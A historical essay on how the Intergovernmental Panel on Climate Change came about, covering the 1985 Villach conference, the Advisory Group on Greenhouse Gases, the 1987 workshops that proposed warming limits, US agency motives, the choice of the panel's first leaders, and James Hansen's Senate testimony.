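The 89 participants came from 29 countries and the three sponsoring organisations. They spent one day on the science, and the chairman, James Bruce of Canada's weather service, remembered very little dissent.

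The participants agreed that methane, nitrous oxide, ozone and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in spray cans and refrigerators were together already almost as important as CO2. If all these gases kept increasing, their combined effect could equal a doubling of CO2 as early as 2030. That would eventually warm the planet by 1.5–4.5°C and raise sea level by 20–140 cm. They wrote that the warming observed so far was consistent with the increase in greenhouse gases but "cannot be ascribed in a scientifically rigorous manner to these factors alone".

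They were much bolder about policy. Governments were planning dams, farms and coastal defences on the assumption that past climate was a reliable guide to the future, which the conference called "no longer a good assumption". It also said that energy and fossil fuel policies could profoundly affect how fast and how far the planet warmed. It asked the three sponsors to set up a small task force on greenhouse gases and, if necessary, to begin considering a global convention.

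In 1980, scientists at a meeting in the same town, chaired by Bolin, had found much the same range of warming and decided that a plan for managing CO2 was premature. Franz points out that the SCOPE review even projected a slightly slower rise in CO2 than the 1980 meeting had. So the scientists must have changed their minds for some reason other than the size of the expected warming.

Bolin and Jaeger both attributed the change to greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide. A new paper by Veerabhadran Ramanathan and colleagues had shown how much these gases added to warming, which moved the projected date of serious warming from late in the next century to within the lifetimes of people already born. This does not quite explain the change, because the National Academy of Sciences had discussed the same gases in 1983 and still recommended only research.

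Malone had urged caution when he testified to Congress in 1984. At Villach he announced "a reversal of a position I held a year or so ago" and said it was time to start framing a convention. He mentioned the other gases, but also the ozone treaty that governments had signed in Vienna that March. The Academy's 1983 report had used the ozone layer as an example of a problem on which even modest international progress took decades. Malone's reversal suggests that the treaty, signed two years after that report, had also made a climate convention seem possible.

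The mix of participants probably mattered too. Many were biologists, engineers or officials of government scientific services who had not followed climate research closely, and the findings surprised them. Some had also heard from decision-makers. An official from the province of Alberta had asked Bruce whether the government was "throwing good money after bad" by rescuing farms from drought if the region was going to stay dry.

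All of them attended as individuals. The sponsors had chosen them and, as Bruce recalled, asked them to "shed their national policy perspectives". A meteorologist employed by a government could therefore endorse a sentence about fossil fuels without clearing it with a ministry, and nobody had to consider whether a particular legislature would accept the conclusions. The Academy's 1983 committee, by contrast, had concentrated on CO2 partly because Congress had asked about it. The same three bodies had also convened the cautious meeting of 1980, so independence was not enough by itself, but it allowed the participants to say what they had come to believe for other reasons.

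However, no government had committed itself to anything. Officials from the US Department of Energy went home and complained loudly that the group was not representative enough to dictate international action. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, considers whether governments could have signed at least a bare framework treaty straight after Villach. Agrawala thinks the science was probably as strong as it had been for ozone, but no coalition of governments supported a treaty, and most of the experts came from rich countries.

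### Gordon Goodman and the Brundtland Report

The conference leaders made almost no effort to publicise their conclusions. Bruce recalled that WMO and UNEP used the report mainly as an internal document. It reached a much larger audience through Gordon Goodman, who was not a climate scientist.

Goodman was a Welsh biologist who had worked to restore land ruined by industry in the Lower Swansea Valley. In the summer of 1971 he went to Stockholm to help prepare SCOPE's first report, on monitoring the global environment, intended for the UN's Stockholm conference the following year. He attended that conference as a member of the British delegation and met the secretary general of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. The Academy later set up the Beijer Institute, a centre for research on energy and the environment funded by a wealthy Swedish businessman, and in 1977 it made Goodman the first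 director.

His office was a few hundred metres from Bolin's department, but most of his projects concerned energy in developing countries, particularly Kenya's firewood shortage. He was very good at raising money and winning over officials. In 1981 he chaired an energy seminar in Ethiopia, whose government he was advising, and a Swedish aid official there admired how he handled a room full of sceptics.

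This experience was useful to the World Commission on Environment and Development, which the UN had created in 1983 to work out how countries could develop without ruining their environment. Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former Norwegian prime minister, led it. Goodman joined its special advisers on energy and worked closely with its secretary general, the Canadian Jim MacNeill. According to *Enter the Earth System*, Goodman wrote the energy and climate chapter of the commission's report and took the climate material from Villach, copying some passages directly.

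The commission published its report, *Our Common Future*, in 1987, and the publisher reprinted it six times that year. When the commission presented the report to the UN General Assembly, delegates, including the representative of the Maldives, seriously discussed climate change.

It is hard to see who would have taken Goodman's place. Franz found no evidence that the people mainly responsible for the SCOPE review or the Villach conference had contacted the commission. Without Goodman, the commission's report would probably still have mentioned warming, because the commission heard from thousands of people, some of whom may have known about Villach. But it might not have adopted the conference's recommendations almost unchanged. Goodman could achieve this without having discovered anything about the climate because he had an institute, experience of energy policy and a place among the advisers,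 and he took his climate science from colleagues he trusted.

Goodman also met Tom Wahman of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a New York foundation, through the commission. The Fund had begun making grants on climate change in 1984 (Northrop and Bailey, 2010, *Sustainable Development Program Review, 2005–2010*). It hoped the commission would issue an agenda for action on climate and found MacNeill and Goodman "favorably disposed if not enthusiastic". In December 1985, two months after Villach, the Fund approved a grant of $100,000, much of which went to the Beijer Institute. The plan was for a series of conferences to build on the scientists' agreement and push governments to act.

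The Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *Beijer Institute*, a short entry in the foundation's account of its own history, credits the project with creating an international advisory group on greenhouse gases and with significant contributions to the Montreal Protocol on ozone. The first claim overstates the project's role, because the scientists at Villach had asked for such a group before the Fund approved the grant, and the conference's three sponsors appointed it. The second claim may be partly true, but the entry gives no details. The grant's clearest effect was to pay for meetings that the advisory group could not afford.

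### Jill Jaeger

Jill Jaeger was a British-born climate researcher living in West Germany. She was less senior than Goodman and did not run an institute, but she had led work on energy and climate at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna. In 1978 she organised a workshop there on carbon dioxide, climate and society, which Bolin attended. The next year she gave the only scientific presentation by a woman at the first World Climate Conference in Geneva.

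A few years later Bolin recruited her for the UNEP review. She had young children, so she travelled to Stockholm at weekends to do the research and help prepare for Villach. She co-wrote and edited the SCOPE volume and wrote parts of the conference report. She met Goodman at the conference, and he later asked her to help with the new advisory group and the workshops he was planning for 1987. She was one of the youngest members of the workshops' steering committee and the only woman on it. She coordinated much of its work and wrote its final report.

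Jaeger then wrote the background paper for the 1988 Toronto conference and edited the advisory group's reports of 1990. By then she had written or edited much of what an official might read from the network. Whoever drafts a report has some say over which parts of a long discussion are included, though it is hard to tell how much of the wording was Jaeger's choice and how much the committee's. Bolin and Goodman brought reputations and institutes to the network, and Jaeger became important to it by doing work that busier and more senior people needed done.

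She also had a small part in how historians remember the network. By 1997 she was deputy director of IIASA, which published the studies by Franz and Agrawala, and she is listed in both as having approved them. Franz had also interviewed her, along with Bolin and Bruce. These connections are no reason to reject the findings, and Agrawala is quite critical of the group's work, but much of what we know about who did what comes from the participants' recollections.

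### An advisory group with no money

In July 1986, the conference's three sponsors responded to the request for a task force by creating the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (AGGG). Agrawala lists its six members as Bolin, Goodman, Manabe, Kenneth Hare of the University of Toronto, G. Golitsyn and M. Kassas, but *Enter the Earth System* includes the American geographer Gilbert White among the six.

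The group had no budget and no clear instructions about which questions to address. It did not have to report to governments, or even to the governing bodies of the three organisations that had appointed it. One observer compared its members to private consultants working for the heads of those organisations. Bolin told Agrawala that he had been "very ambivalent" about the group because it had "no money and no muscle". He also thought six people could not represent all of climate science.

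Bolin had fought hard in 1964 for a small committee with freedom to act, but that committee was planning research, which scientists would carry out themselves once they had the money. The AGGG was supposed to advise on greenhouse gases, which only governments could do much about. A government that had played no part in the group's work, and knew little about it, had no particular reason to listen. Bolin left when Tolba invited him to chair the IPCC, where he acted as a mediator between researchers and governments, according to *Scientific expertise in early international negotiations on climate change* (Granado Torres, 2025).

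### Villach and Bellagio, 1987

At the AGGG's first meeting, Goodman proposed two workshops on policy. Michael Oppenheimer and George Woodwell, two American scientists from environmental organisations, helped him start the project, and a ten-member steering committee planned it. The committee included Bolin, Hare, Jaeger and the head of a Canadian government weather agency. The Rockefeller money covered part of the cost, and other American foundations, UNEP and the governments of Austria and Sweden also contributed.

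The workshops took place under the AGGG's name, but Agrawala points out that many AGGG members were too busy to have much control over them. The workshops' proposals therefore had even less official standing than the AGGG did.

About fifty scientists and technical experts met at Villach from 28 September to 2 October to discuss how warming would affect different regions. In November, 24 people met at the Rockefeller Foundation's centre in Bellagio to consider what governments could do. Only nine people attended both meetings. The Bellagio group included officials from the United States, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany, as well as MacNeill and two of the Canadians organising the Toronto conference. Spending several days discussing a proposal perhaps made officials more likely to raise it with their governments than if they had received it by post.

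Earlier assessments had usually started from emissions and estimated the warming they would cause. The 1987 group worked in the opposite direction:

1. They asked how fast a change ecosystems and societies could tolerate. Ecologists had estimated how quickly tree species could migrate as the climate shifted, and a Dutch coastal engineer, Pier Vellinga, knew what it cost to keep out a rising sea.
2. From this they proposed limits: warming of no more than 0.1°C per decade, and a rise in sea level of no more than 20 to 50 mm per decade.
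3. They then calculated the emissions that would keep the world within the limit on warming. CO2 emissions might have to fall by as much as two-thirds, which would require large reductions in the use of fossil fuels.

The group now gave little attention to the other greenhouse gases, which had caused excitement in 1985. It thought existing technology could cut them by half or more, and went back to CO2 and energy. Franz concludes that these gases had mattered at Villach mainly because they justified urgency.

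### Should scientists have proposed a limit?

Agrawala objects to the limits on two grounds. First, a particular forest or coast may have a threshold beyond which it suffers badly, but the scientific basis for applying one figure to all natural systems and economies was still questionable ten years later. Second, Agrawala thinks scientists were not qualified to decide that one rate of warming is "tolerable" and a slightly higher one "dangerous", because that is a value judgement.

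The participants knew about the uncertainty, but argued that if governments waited until it was acceptably small, most responses would come too late. They also thought a long-term target would be useful because governments could measure their policies against it. Without a specific target, such as a limit of 0.1°C per decade, a country could promise to take warming seriously and claim success whatever it did. Several participants told Franz that they had chosen targets for this reason.

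The American climatologist Stephen Schneider told a Senate hearing in 1988 that whether to act depends on whether people are more afraid of rapid change or of spending money now to guard against it. He said he believed in insurance, but added that this was "not a judgment that is scientific".

Agrawala is right that the speed at which trees migrate does not determine how much forest a government should be willing to lose, but this objection applies mainly to the choice of limit. Once someone has chosen a limit, calculating the necessary emissions cuts is a scientific problem, and a government that preferred a different limit could have asked for a new calculation. Governments had not proposed any limit of their own in 1987, so if the scientists had kept quiet, officials would have had nothing to accept or reject. The main risk was that people would mistake the limit for a scientific finding.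 Schneider's way of speaking reduces that risk, though one witness can be frank about his values more easily than a committee that has to agree on every sentence.

The 2°C limit is the best-known target to come out of these proposals. After the workshops, the AGGG appointed Vellinga and Peter Gleick, who had both been at Villach in 1987, to lead a working group on targets. The group's 1990 report considered limiting the total temperature rise to 1°C or 2°C, as well as limiting the rate of warming to 0.1°C per decade. Vellinga developed the 2°C limit in a 1991 article. The European Union made the limit the basis of its climate policy in 1996, and governments endorsed it in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009.

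## Who decided to create the IPCC, and what did scientists contribute?

Officials in Washington worked out the idea of the IPCC in 1986, and WMO's member governments adopted it in mid-1987. The officials settled on a panel made up of governments when US agencies could not agree on how to answer a letter. Scientists had raised the problem, and a few later influenced the panel's design, but the conference at Villach had asked only for a small task force.

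### Tolba's letter to George Shultz

Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, wanted a climate treaty. UNEP's long-range plan of 1985 already called for one, and he hoped to repeat the success of that year's ozone convention. After Villach, Tolba began consulting WMO and ICSU about a treaty. He also wrote to George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, urging the United States to act.

The American answer mattered more than most because, as Agrawala points out, the United States emitted more greenhouse gases and gave the UN more money than any other country, and had the most experience of assessing climate research.

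The agencies discussed Tolba's letter during 1986 on the National Climate Program Policy Board, which Congress had created in 1978. Alan Hecht and Dennis Tirpak, two officials who took part, give the fullest account in *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* (1995). They write that most agencies opposed negotiating a treaty. Senior officials considered the evidence for warming contradictory and incomplete and expected any policy to be expensive. The Department of Energy also objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. The EPA and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty but suggested that governments might first prepare a scientific assessment of their own.

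Agrawala suspects that rivalry with the organisers of the Villach meetings was another reason for the Department of Energy's objection. In the early 1980s the department was preparing its own assessment of climate change and competing with them for many of the same scientists, some of whom preferred the international work. Department officials tried to promote their assessment at Villach in 1985, with limited success.

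The agencies settled on recommending an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. This satisfied the Department of Energy, because governments would choose the experts, and it gave the White House a reason to put off expensive decisions. The EPA and the State Department had recently worked together on the ozone treaty, where a joint scientific assessment had helped governments agree, and they could hope a climate assessment would do the same.

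The Americans proposed that WMO and UNEP run the mechanism together. WMO was the obvious sponsor for the science but knew little about policy responses. ICSU, which was more interested in research than in policy, dropped out. As a non-governmental body, it would have been an odd host for an intergovernmental panel.

### From a resolution to a first meeting

WMO's Congress, its highest body, met in Geneva from 4 to 28 May 1987, according to the United Nations' *World Meteorological Organization (WMO)* (1987). The US government had already told WMO's staff what it wanted. The delegates asked WMO's Executive Council to arrange "appropriate mechanisms" for further work on greenhouse gases. About a week later, the Council passed a resolution asking WMO's secretary-general, the Nigerian G. O. P. Obasi, to work with Tolba to set up an intergovernmental mechanism. Agrawala dates this resolution to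 early June, while *Origin and Design* dates it to May. June fits better with the Congress's closing date.

UNEP's governing body soon urged Tolba to cooperate. According to its decision, UNEP (1987), Obasi had been asked to explore the idea and to establish the mechanism "after appropriate consultation with Governments". So by mid-1987 governments had approved an intergovernmental assessment but had not yet settled its name, membership or exact scope.

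Officials in several US agencies spent the following months exchanging drafts. Agrawala describes this as a back-room effort, much of it "still shrouded in mystery". The US government never formally sent the resulting proposal to WMO, partly because its permanent representative there resisted the idea. WMO had followed the drafting closely, so its staff took the proposal to UNEP themselves. On 25 March 1988 Obasi wrote to member governments to ask whether they wanted to join an "Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change".

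The panel first met in Geneva from 9 to 11 November 1988. James Bruce opened the session, according to the IPCC's report of it, *WMO/UNEP Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (1988). He had chaired the Villach conference three years earlier and was now acting deputy secretary-general of WMO. Only one environmental advocacy group attended. Many others had gone to a conference in Hamburg instead, so they presumably did not expect much from the new panel.

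### Did the workshops and the Toronto conference lead to the IPCC?

Michael Oppenheimer, who had helped to start the 1987 workshops at Villach and Bellagio, gave a different history in 1989. He wrote that the Bellagio report provided a basis for the recommendations of the Toronto conference, which gave impetus to the formation of the IPCC. Many analysts have told the story in roughly this order. This version appeals to scientists because it presents the IPCC as the result of their own campaign.

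Agrawala's objection is that the dates are wrong.

| Date | Steps towards the IPCC | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | US agencies agree to recommend an intergovernmental mechanism | WMO, UNEP and ICSU create the AGGG in July |
| May–June 1987 | WMO's Congress and Executive Council adopt the idea | |
| September–November 1987 | US agencies draft proposals | Workshops at Villach and Bellagio |
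| March 1988 | Obasi invites governments to join | |
| Summer 1988 | WMO and UNEP agree on tentative terms of reference | Heat and drought in North America; the Toronto conference |
| November 1988 | First session in Geneva | |

The Executive Council passed its resolution a few months before the workshops and a year before the Toronto conference and the hot summer of 1988. In its 1987 decision, UNEP both urged Tolba to help with the new mechanism and supported the conference that Canada was planning for June 1988. This supports Agrawala's account, because governments were preparing for both at once and neither can have been the original reason for the other.

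This disproves the simple sequence, but the workshops may still have had some effect. Governments had approved only an outline in 1987, and WMO's council passed a further resolution the next year. In that resolution, *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (1988), the council refers to recent international meetings that had "suggested actions towards developing policies for responding to climatic change". Jill Jaeger edited the report on the workshops, which WMO published that year as *Developing Policies for Responding to Climatic Change*, so whoever drafted the resolution had very probably seen it. Agrawala also allows that the workshops, Toronto and the summer heat may have increased interest in the panel once it existed.

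Oppenheimer's later account is closer to Agrawala's. In his 2007 blog post *How the IPCC Got Started*, he credits Tolba's letter with starting the discussion inside the US government. He still thinks the activist scientists around the AGGG mattered, but for a less flattering reason. William Nitze, a State Department official, wrote to him a few years after the events that the group's activities had played a significant role because the US government wanted, among other things, to stop the activists from controlling the policy agenda.

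American officials could have worried about the activists before any workshop took place, since the activists had their first grant by December 1985 and the AGGG existed from July 1986. However, Oppenheimer reports the letter from memory, and Nitze may have been polite to someone who cared about the answer. It is reasonable to think that the activists gave officials one more reason to want a government panel, though probably a smaller one than Tolba's push for a treaty.

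Academic writing on the IPCC has often given scientists more credit than this. The review chapter *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority* describes a line of scholarship, going back to 1991, that treats the founding as the success of an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and bring it to policymakers. Hughes (2024) notes that studies of other environmental issues challenge the idea that scientists are so central.

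The epistemic community account explains why officials were considering climate at all. Without the Villach report, Tolba would have had much less to write to Shultz about. But the account doesn't explain why governments made the IPCC the kind of body it was. The scientists had already received the task force they had asked for, the AGGG, and American officials wanted an intergovernmental panel partly because they distrusted that group.

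Bolin, at least, seems to have wanted something similar for his own reasons. In the mid-1980s the American climatologist Stephen Schneider told him that another assessment might not be worth the effort. According to *Origin and Design*, Bolin replied that many developing countries did not trust assessments made without their own scientists and policymakers. "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?" he asked. Schneider published this conversation in 1991, when Bolin was already running the IPCC, so hindsight may have shaped his account. But it fits Bolin's complaint that six people could not represent climate science.

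### What else could governments have done?

Agrawala also asks whether governments needed an intergovernmental panel, by going through the alternatives they had.

Tolba wanted a treaty straight after Villach, but no coalition of governments supported one. The Policy Board's debate supports Agrawala's view that the obstacle was political, since most of the US agencies present opposed even starting negotiations. A serious climate policy might mean rebuilding the energy supply of most economies. Weak science was not the obstacle, because the evidence on warming in 1985 was probably much stronger than the evidence on acid rain had been in 1979, when governments signed a convention on cross-border air pollution.

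Governments could instead have relied on a stronger AGGG. Finding money for the group was probably easier than finding a role for governments, which had no say in its work. If WMO and UNEP had let governments set the group's questions, add members from more countries and receive its reports, the result would have been very similar to the IPCC.

A third possibility was to copy the ozone assessments, in which governments had taken little part. Peter Usher, Tolba's main adviser in the ozone negotiations, thought this could not work again. Scientists had assessed the ozone problem fairly quietly before politicians took much notice, he told Agrawala, but "climate change was born in politics". Governments had seen the ozone assessments lead to a treaty, and a treaty on fossil fuels would cost them far more.

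Finally, governments might have created an intergovernmental panel sooner. WMO had appointed a panel of climate experts in 1974, and another the next year at the request of the UN General Assembly. Agrawala thinks the science was then too sketchy to interest policymakers. Even in 1979, the year of the first World Climate Conference, the science justified curiosity more than serious concern. On this view, the earliest real opportunity came right after Villach in 1985, when governments could have skipped the AGGG. They corrected the mistake within about two years, which is fast for international organisations.

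This last argument is weaker than the others. Estimates of the warming from doubled CO2 barely changed between 1979 and the 1985 Villach conference. The new calculations on other gases made the problem more urgent, but by then UNEP's director also had an ozone convention to imitate. In 1980, the lack of a sponsor would have been at least as much of an obstacle to an intergovernmental panel as the lack of evidence.

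The whole reconstruction also warrants some caution. Agrawala relies on Hecht and Tirpak for the Policy Board's debate, so the two accounts are not independent. Much of the rest relies on interviews from 1997 with people such as Bolin and Döös, so the explanations of why people acted often depend on memory, although the dates of the resolutions do not. Agrawala had also worked for the IPCC as an analyst in 1994–95.

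### Bo Döös, N. Sundararaman and the design of the panel

Individual scientists had more influence on the details of the IPCC than on the decision to create it. Hecht, Bo Döös and others at the National Climate Program Office wrote one of the American drafts that most resembled the eventual IPCC. Döös was a Swedish meteorologist who had directed the World Climate Programme and had worked with Bolin on the review for UNEP. In the mid-1970s he had gained experience of the intergovernmental panel for the Global Weather Experiment, part of Bolin's Global Atmospheric Research Programme. He proposed a similar "Intergovernmental Panel on the Assessment of Climate Change".

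The IPCC's design drew partly on a programme that Bolin had spent much of the 1960s setting up. The resemblance was limited, because the weather panel had dealt with a research project and the IPCC would deal with a dispute about energy. Under the final American draft, the members would include countries making major contributions to the subject, with adequate representation from every region, and international organisations would attend as observers.

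The drafters also had to decide what the panel would assess. It could have covered only the physical science, as Charney's panel had. Physical scientists could estimate how much the planet would warm more confidently than economists could estimate the cost of the damage or of preventing it, so keeping the two apart might have protected the firmer conclusions. A broad assessment would also take more time and money, but governments needed to know about more than temperatures, and it would show them the gaps between disciplines.

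Agrawala attributes the broad scope partly to N. Sundararaman, a scientist from the US Federal Aviation Administration on loan to WMO. He began his career on the Climatic Impact Assessment Program, which the US Department of Transportation ran from 1971 to 1975, during the debate over whether supersonic aircraft would harm the atmosphere. That programme had covered a wide range of questions, and Sundararaman thought the new panel should do the same. He reportedly pressed this view on former colleagues in the US agencies. He also helped draft the Executive Council's 1987 resolution, which asked for assessments of the "magnitude, timing and potential impact" of climate change. In May 1988 he became the IPCC's secretary.

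Sundararaman plausibly helped broaden the IPCC's task, but others were pushing in the same direction. The 1987 resolution did not mention policy responses, which WMO and UNEP added in the summer of 1988. Shortly before the IPCC's first session, Malta proposed a UN resolution asking it to review possible responses, existing treaties and elements for a future climate convention. The IPCC's report would also be the first official international assessment of climate change, which was a good reason to cover the whole subject. Without Sundararaman, the IPCC might have started with a narrower task, but governments would probably have widened it before long.

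Malta's list raised the question of whether the panel needed five working groups. In his opening speech, "Warming: Warning", Tolba suggested three, on science, impacts and policy responses. Most delegations agreed, and the IPCC gave the legal questions to the third group. The US government had hoped to limit Tolba's control over climate policy, but he still had considerable influence on how the panel divided its work.

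### How the leaders were chosen

The delegates elected Bolin chairman at the first session. Hecht and Tirpak recall that agreement on him came quickly because people respected both his science and his objectivity about policy. His reputation for objectivity is a little surprising, since he had sat on the committee behind the 1987 workshops and their proposed limits on warming. He had worked with the activists without others seeing him as one.

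His nationality probably helped too. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain each took a working group, and a Swede could chair the whole panel without upsetting the balance among them. Agrawala suggests that the US agencies, WMO, UNEP and the other governments wanted such different things that none of them could control the assessment, so they had to accept an independent scientist they all trusted.

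Agrawala also thinks that Bolin's reputation drew other eminent scientists to the panel. Their presence attracted more, and a panel of respected scientists could better resist political pressure. The IPCC might have failed at the start or slowly lost its credibility if a bureaucrat or a less distinguished scientist had led it. Nobody can test this, but it is one of the better reasons for thinking that Bolin's earlier career mattered, because officials could create a panel without him but could not order good scientists to spend two years working for it.

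The governments had negotiated the other posts in advance. NOAA and NASA wanted the United States to chair the science group, while the State Department and the EPA preferred the policy group. After hours of argument at home and abroad, the State Department and the EPA got their way.

| Post | Chairman | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Whole panel | Bert Bolin, Sweden | Meteorologist; organiser of international research and assessments |
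| Working Group I, science | John Houghton, Britain | Physicist; head of the UK Meteorological Office |
| Working Group II, impacts | Yuri Izrael, Soviet Union | Physicist and mathematician; long involved with WMO |
| Working Group III, policy responses | Fred Bernthal, United States | State Department official |

Houghton also had long experience of WMO. *Balancing Scientific Credibility and Political Legitimacy* (Hirst, 2014) identifies him as chief executive of the Meteorological Office, a post that gave him both standing and staff. The IPCC's list of officers shows a core team at the Meteorological Office with a coordinator, editors and computing support, a kind of support the AGGG had never had.

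Izrael's appointment gave the Soviet Union a leading part in a process that some Soviet scientists distrusted. A group around the climatologist Mikhail Budyko argued that warming would benefit farming in Russia and elsewhere. Izrael also had good connections in Washington. The EPA had worked with him for years, so it took charge of the American contribution to Izrael's group. In 1990 Izrael, Budyko, Hecht and another American scientist published a joint US–Soviet report on future climates.

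Bernthal worked in the State Department's bureau for oceans, environment and science. He was the only one of the four whom a government had chosen mainly because he was its official. His appointment made some sense for the policy group, where delegates would argue about what their countries might have to do, and it gave the US government the chair in the discussion that worried it most.

People from other countries also held posts in the IPCC. A. Al Gain of Saudi Arabia became vice-chairman of the panel, and J. A. Adejokun of Nigeria became its rapporteur. Senegal and Brazil supplied vice-chairmen for the science group. The French diplomat Jean Ripert, who chaired a special committee on developing countries, later chaired the treaty negotiations.

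### What did the US government want?

Delay is the motive for creating the panel with the most direct evidence. Hecht and Tirpak write that some agencies saw the panel as a way to "buy time" before serious policy decisions, and say they have a clear record of the discussion. Oppenheimer calls the IPCC partly the result of "a miscalculation by the Reagan Administration". He suspects that officials expected ordinary scientists to take years to reach any conclusion and then express it in language nobody could follow.

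Other American officials saw the panel as a route to a treaty. This claim also comes from Hecht and Tirpak, who wrote as senior EPA officials after governments had signed the convention, so they had some reason to present their agency as far-sighted. The State Department papers that Wampler (2015) published in *U.S. Climate Change Policy in the 1980s* seem to support their account, but are poor evidence of what the agencies wanted in 1986. In February 1989 Bernthal sent a colleague briefing material that said of climate change, "We simply cannot wait". By then George H. W. Bush was president and, according to Hecht and Tirpak, the official attitude to a treaty had reversed after the 1988 election.

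Agrawala reports a third motive, to keep Tolba from dominating climate policy as he had dominated ozone. Tolba had offended some of America's close allies in Latin America during the ozone talks, and WMO reportedly shared the concern. But Wampler's documents include a State Department memo from 8 May 1987, while WMO's Congress was sitting, that supported Tolba's handling of the ozone negotiations, where his draft was close to what the Americans wanted. If Tolba was good at getting governments to sign treaties, the US government had reason to support him on ozone and to be wary of him on climate.

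Some scholars think the United States wanted control more generally. Allan reports the view that governments created the IPCC to "reassert governmental control" over the science. *Origin and Design* cites Peter Haas and David McCabe, who argue that the United States wanted firm control over any discussion of limiting emissions. In 1988, the IPCC was the only political body for that discussion. The United States reportedly used its position as chair of the policy group to praise its domestic efforts and argue that nothing further was urgent.

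Each agency could accept the same panel for its own reasons. Delay is the motive with the strongest evidence, but it alone would not explain why the EPA and the State Department supported the plan. If the other agencies hoped to postpone a treaty for many years, they did not succeed. The IPCC finished its first report in 1990, and treaty negotiations began in February 1991.

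## How did James Hansen come to testify, and why was he heard in 1988?

By the time James Hansen testified to the Senate on 23 June 1988, the WMO had already invited governments to join the IPCC, so he had little to do with its creation, but his testimony made global warming front-page news in the United States. He had given the same Senate committee a similar warning the previous November, when hardly anyone came. Comparing the two hearings is one of the better ways to separate the effect of Hansen's work from that of the weather, although he also changed what he said between them.

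### From Venus to the Earth

Hansen trained in physics and astronomy at the University of Iowa and earned his doctorate in 1967, according to his CV at Columbia University (2024). He then went to the Goddard Institute for Space Studies, a small NASA laboratory in New York, where he studied other planets. NYU's *Dr. James E. Hansen* credits him with helping to identify the clouds of Venus as sulphuric acid. He turned to the Earth's climate in the late 1970s. The work was similar, because in both cases he had to calculate how the gases and particles in an atmosphere absorb and scatter radiation.

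Hansen first built a record of global temperature, which he described to the historian Spencer Weart (Weart (2000), *Interview of James Hansen*). Around 1977 he began combining readings from weather stations. Stations up to a thousand kilometres apart warmed and cooled together, so one station could represent a large region. This let his group estimate temperatures for the Southern Hemisphere, which the best earlier averages had left out. During the 1980s the group began updating its estimates almost as soon as readings came in, so Hansen knew by June 1988 that the year was breaking records.

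His group also built a three-dimensional climate model and used it to study how strongly and how quickly the planet responds to CO2. Hansen presented the reasoning at a 1982 symposium funded by the oil company Exxon, and he explains it in a draft chapter titled *Exxon* (Hansen, 2026). Doubling CO2 would by itself warm the planet by about 1.2°C, and feedbacks from water vapour, sea ice and clouds amplify that warming. If these feedbacks account for a fraction *g* of the final warming, the total is 1.2°C ÷ (1 − *g*). His colleague Andy Lacis estimated 0.4 for water vapour, 0.1 for sea ice and 0.2 for clouds, which makes *g* 0.7 and the total warming 4°C.

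A more sensitive planet also takes longer to warm, because feedbacks act only after the surface has begun to warm, and the deep ocean absorbs heat in the meantime. Hansen's group calculated that the response time grows with the square of the sensitivity. If a planet that eventually warms by 2°C needs 25 years to reach most of that warming, one that eventually warms by 4.2°C, as in their model, needs about 110 years.

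Hansen thinks this undermines the low estimate of warming in the National Academy's 1983 report, because the scientists behind it assumed a response time of about 15 years regardless of the climate's sensitivity. If the response takes a century, warming could be small so far and large later. Wallace Broecker, a geochemist at Columbia, disputed the long response time and trusted a European model that gave a much shorter one.

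### The 1981 paper and Rafe Pomerance

Hansen became known outside his field in August 1981, when he and six colleagues published a paper in *Science*. They reported that the world had warmed by about 0.4°C in a century and predicted that the warming would stand out from natural variation much sooner than most scientists expected. They also recommended using fossil fuels only "as necessary" and developing other sources of energy.

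Hansen was partly responsible for the publicity. Editors had returned the paper several times because it was too long, and a few days before it was published, he sent a copy to Walter Sullivan of the *New York Times*. Sullivan's article ran on the front page, and both the *Times* and the *Washington Post* published editorials. A news report from that year, later reprinted by the environmental magazine Grist, noted that the team had attributed the cooling of the preceding decades to volcanic dust, and that their model might be seriously flawed if they were wrong.

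Hansen then lost his funding, though it is unclear how much the paper contributed. When NASA declined to renew the grant that had paid for the work, an official at the Department of Energy promised to take over the funding. That official's successor, Fred Koomanoff, refused in late November 1981. According to Nathaniel Rich's *Losing Earth* (2018), a history of American climate politics in the 1980s, Hansen had to let five people go, half his staff. Hansen told Weart that the publicity had clearly not helped him with the department. Its scientists had held a workshop that seemed to him meant mainly to dispute the paper, and one of them published a criticism in *Science*. But Koomanoff was a budget-cutter in an administration that wanted to end the department's whole CO2 programme, so he might have refused Hansen anyway.

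The *Times* article also brought Rafe Pomerance to see Hansen at the Goddard Institute. Pomerance, the Friends of the Earth lobbyist who had arranged briefings for Carter's officials in 1979, wanted to get warming back into the news. He thought hearings attracted more coverage than studies or speeches, but a hearing needed something new to report. Hansen spoke plainly and was willing to discuss what his results meant for policy. In Rich's account, Pomerance asked him whether he was willing to be a witness.

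Hansen first testified on 25 March 1982, at one of the hearings Al Gore organised to defend the Department of Energy's CO2 research. He told a nearly empty room that "within 10 or 20 years" climate change would clearly exceed natural variability. Hansen believed the committee had invited him because newspapers had covered his work, and he thought Pomerance had probably introduced him. After the hearing, a committee aide offered to forward his funding proposal to the department. Hansen decided against it because he doubted that money won through politicians would last.

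### The hearings of 1986 and 1987

| | June 1986 | November 1987 | June 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called by | John Chafee, Republican, for an environment subcommittee | Bennett Johnston, Democrat, for the energy committee | Timothy Wirth, Democrat, for the energy committee |
| Subject | Ozone and the greenhouse effect | Greenhouse effect | Greenhouse effect |
| Main claim | Warming would come sooner and be greater than expected | Major changes were certain, with most of the globe much warmer by the 2010s | Warming had begun, and the greenhouse effect was very probably the cause |
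| Circumstances | Ozone hole in the news | A cold, rainy day | Drought and record heat |
| Coverage | Front page of the *Washington Post*, many other papers | Very little | Front page of the *New York Times*, dozens of other papers, network television |

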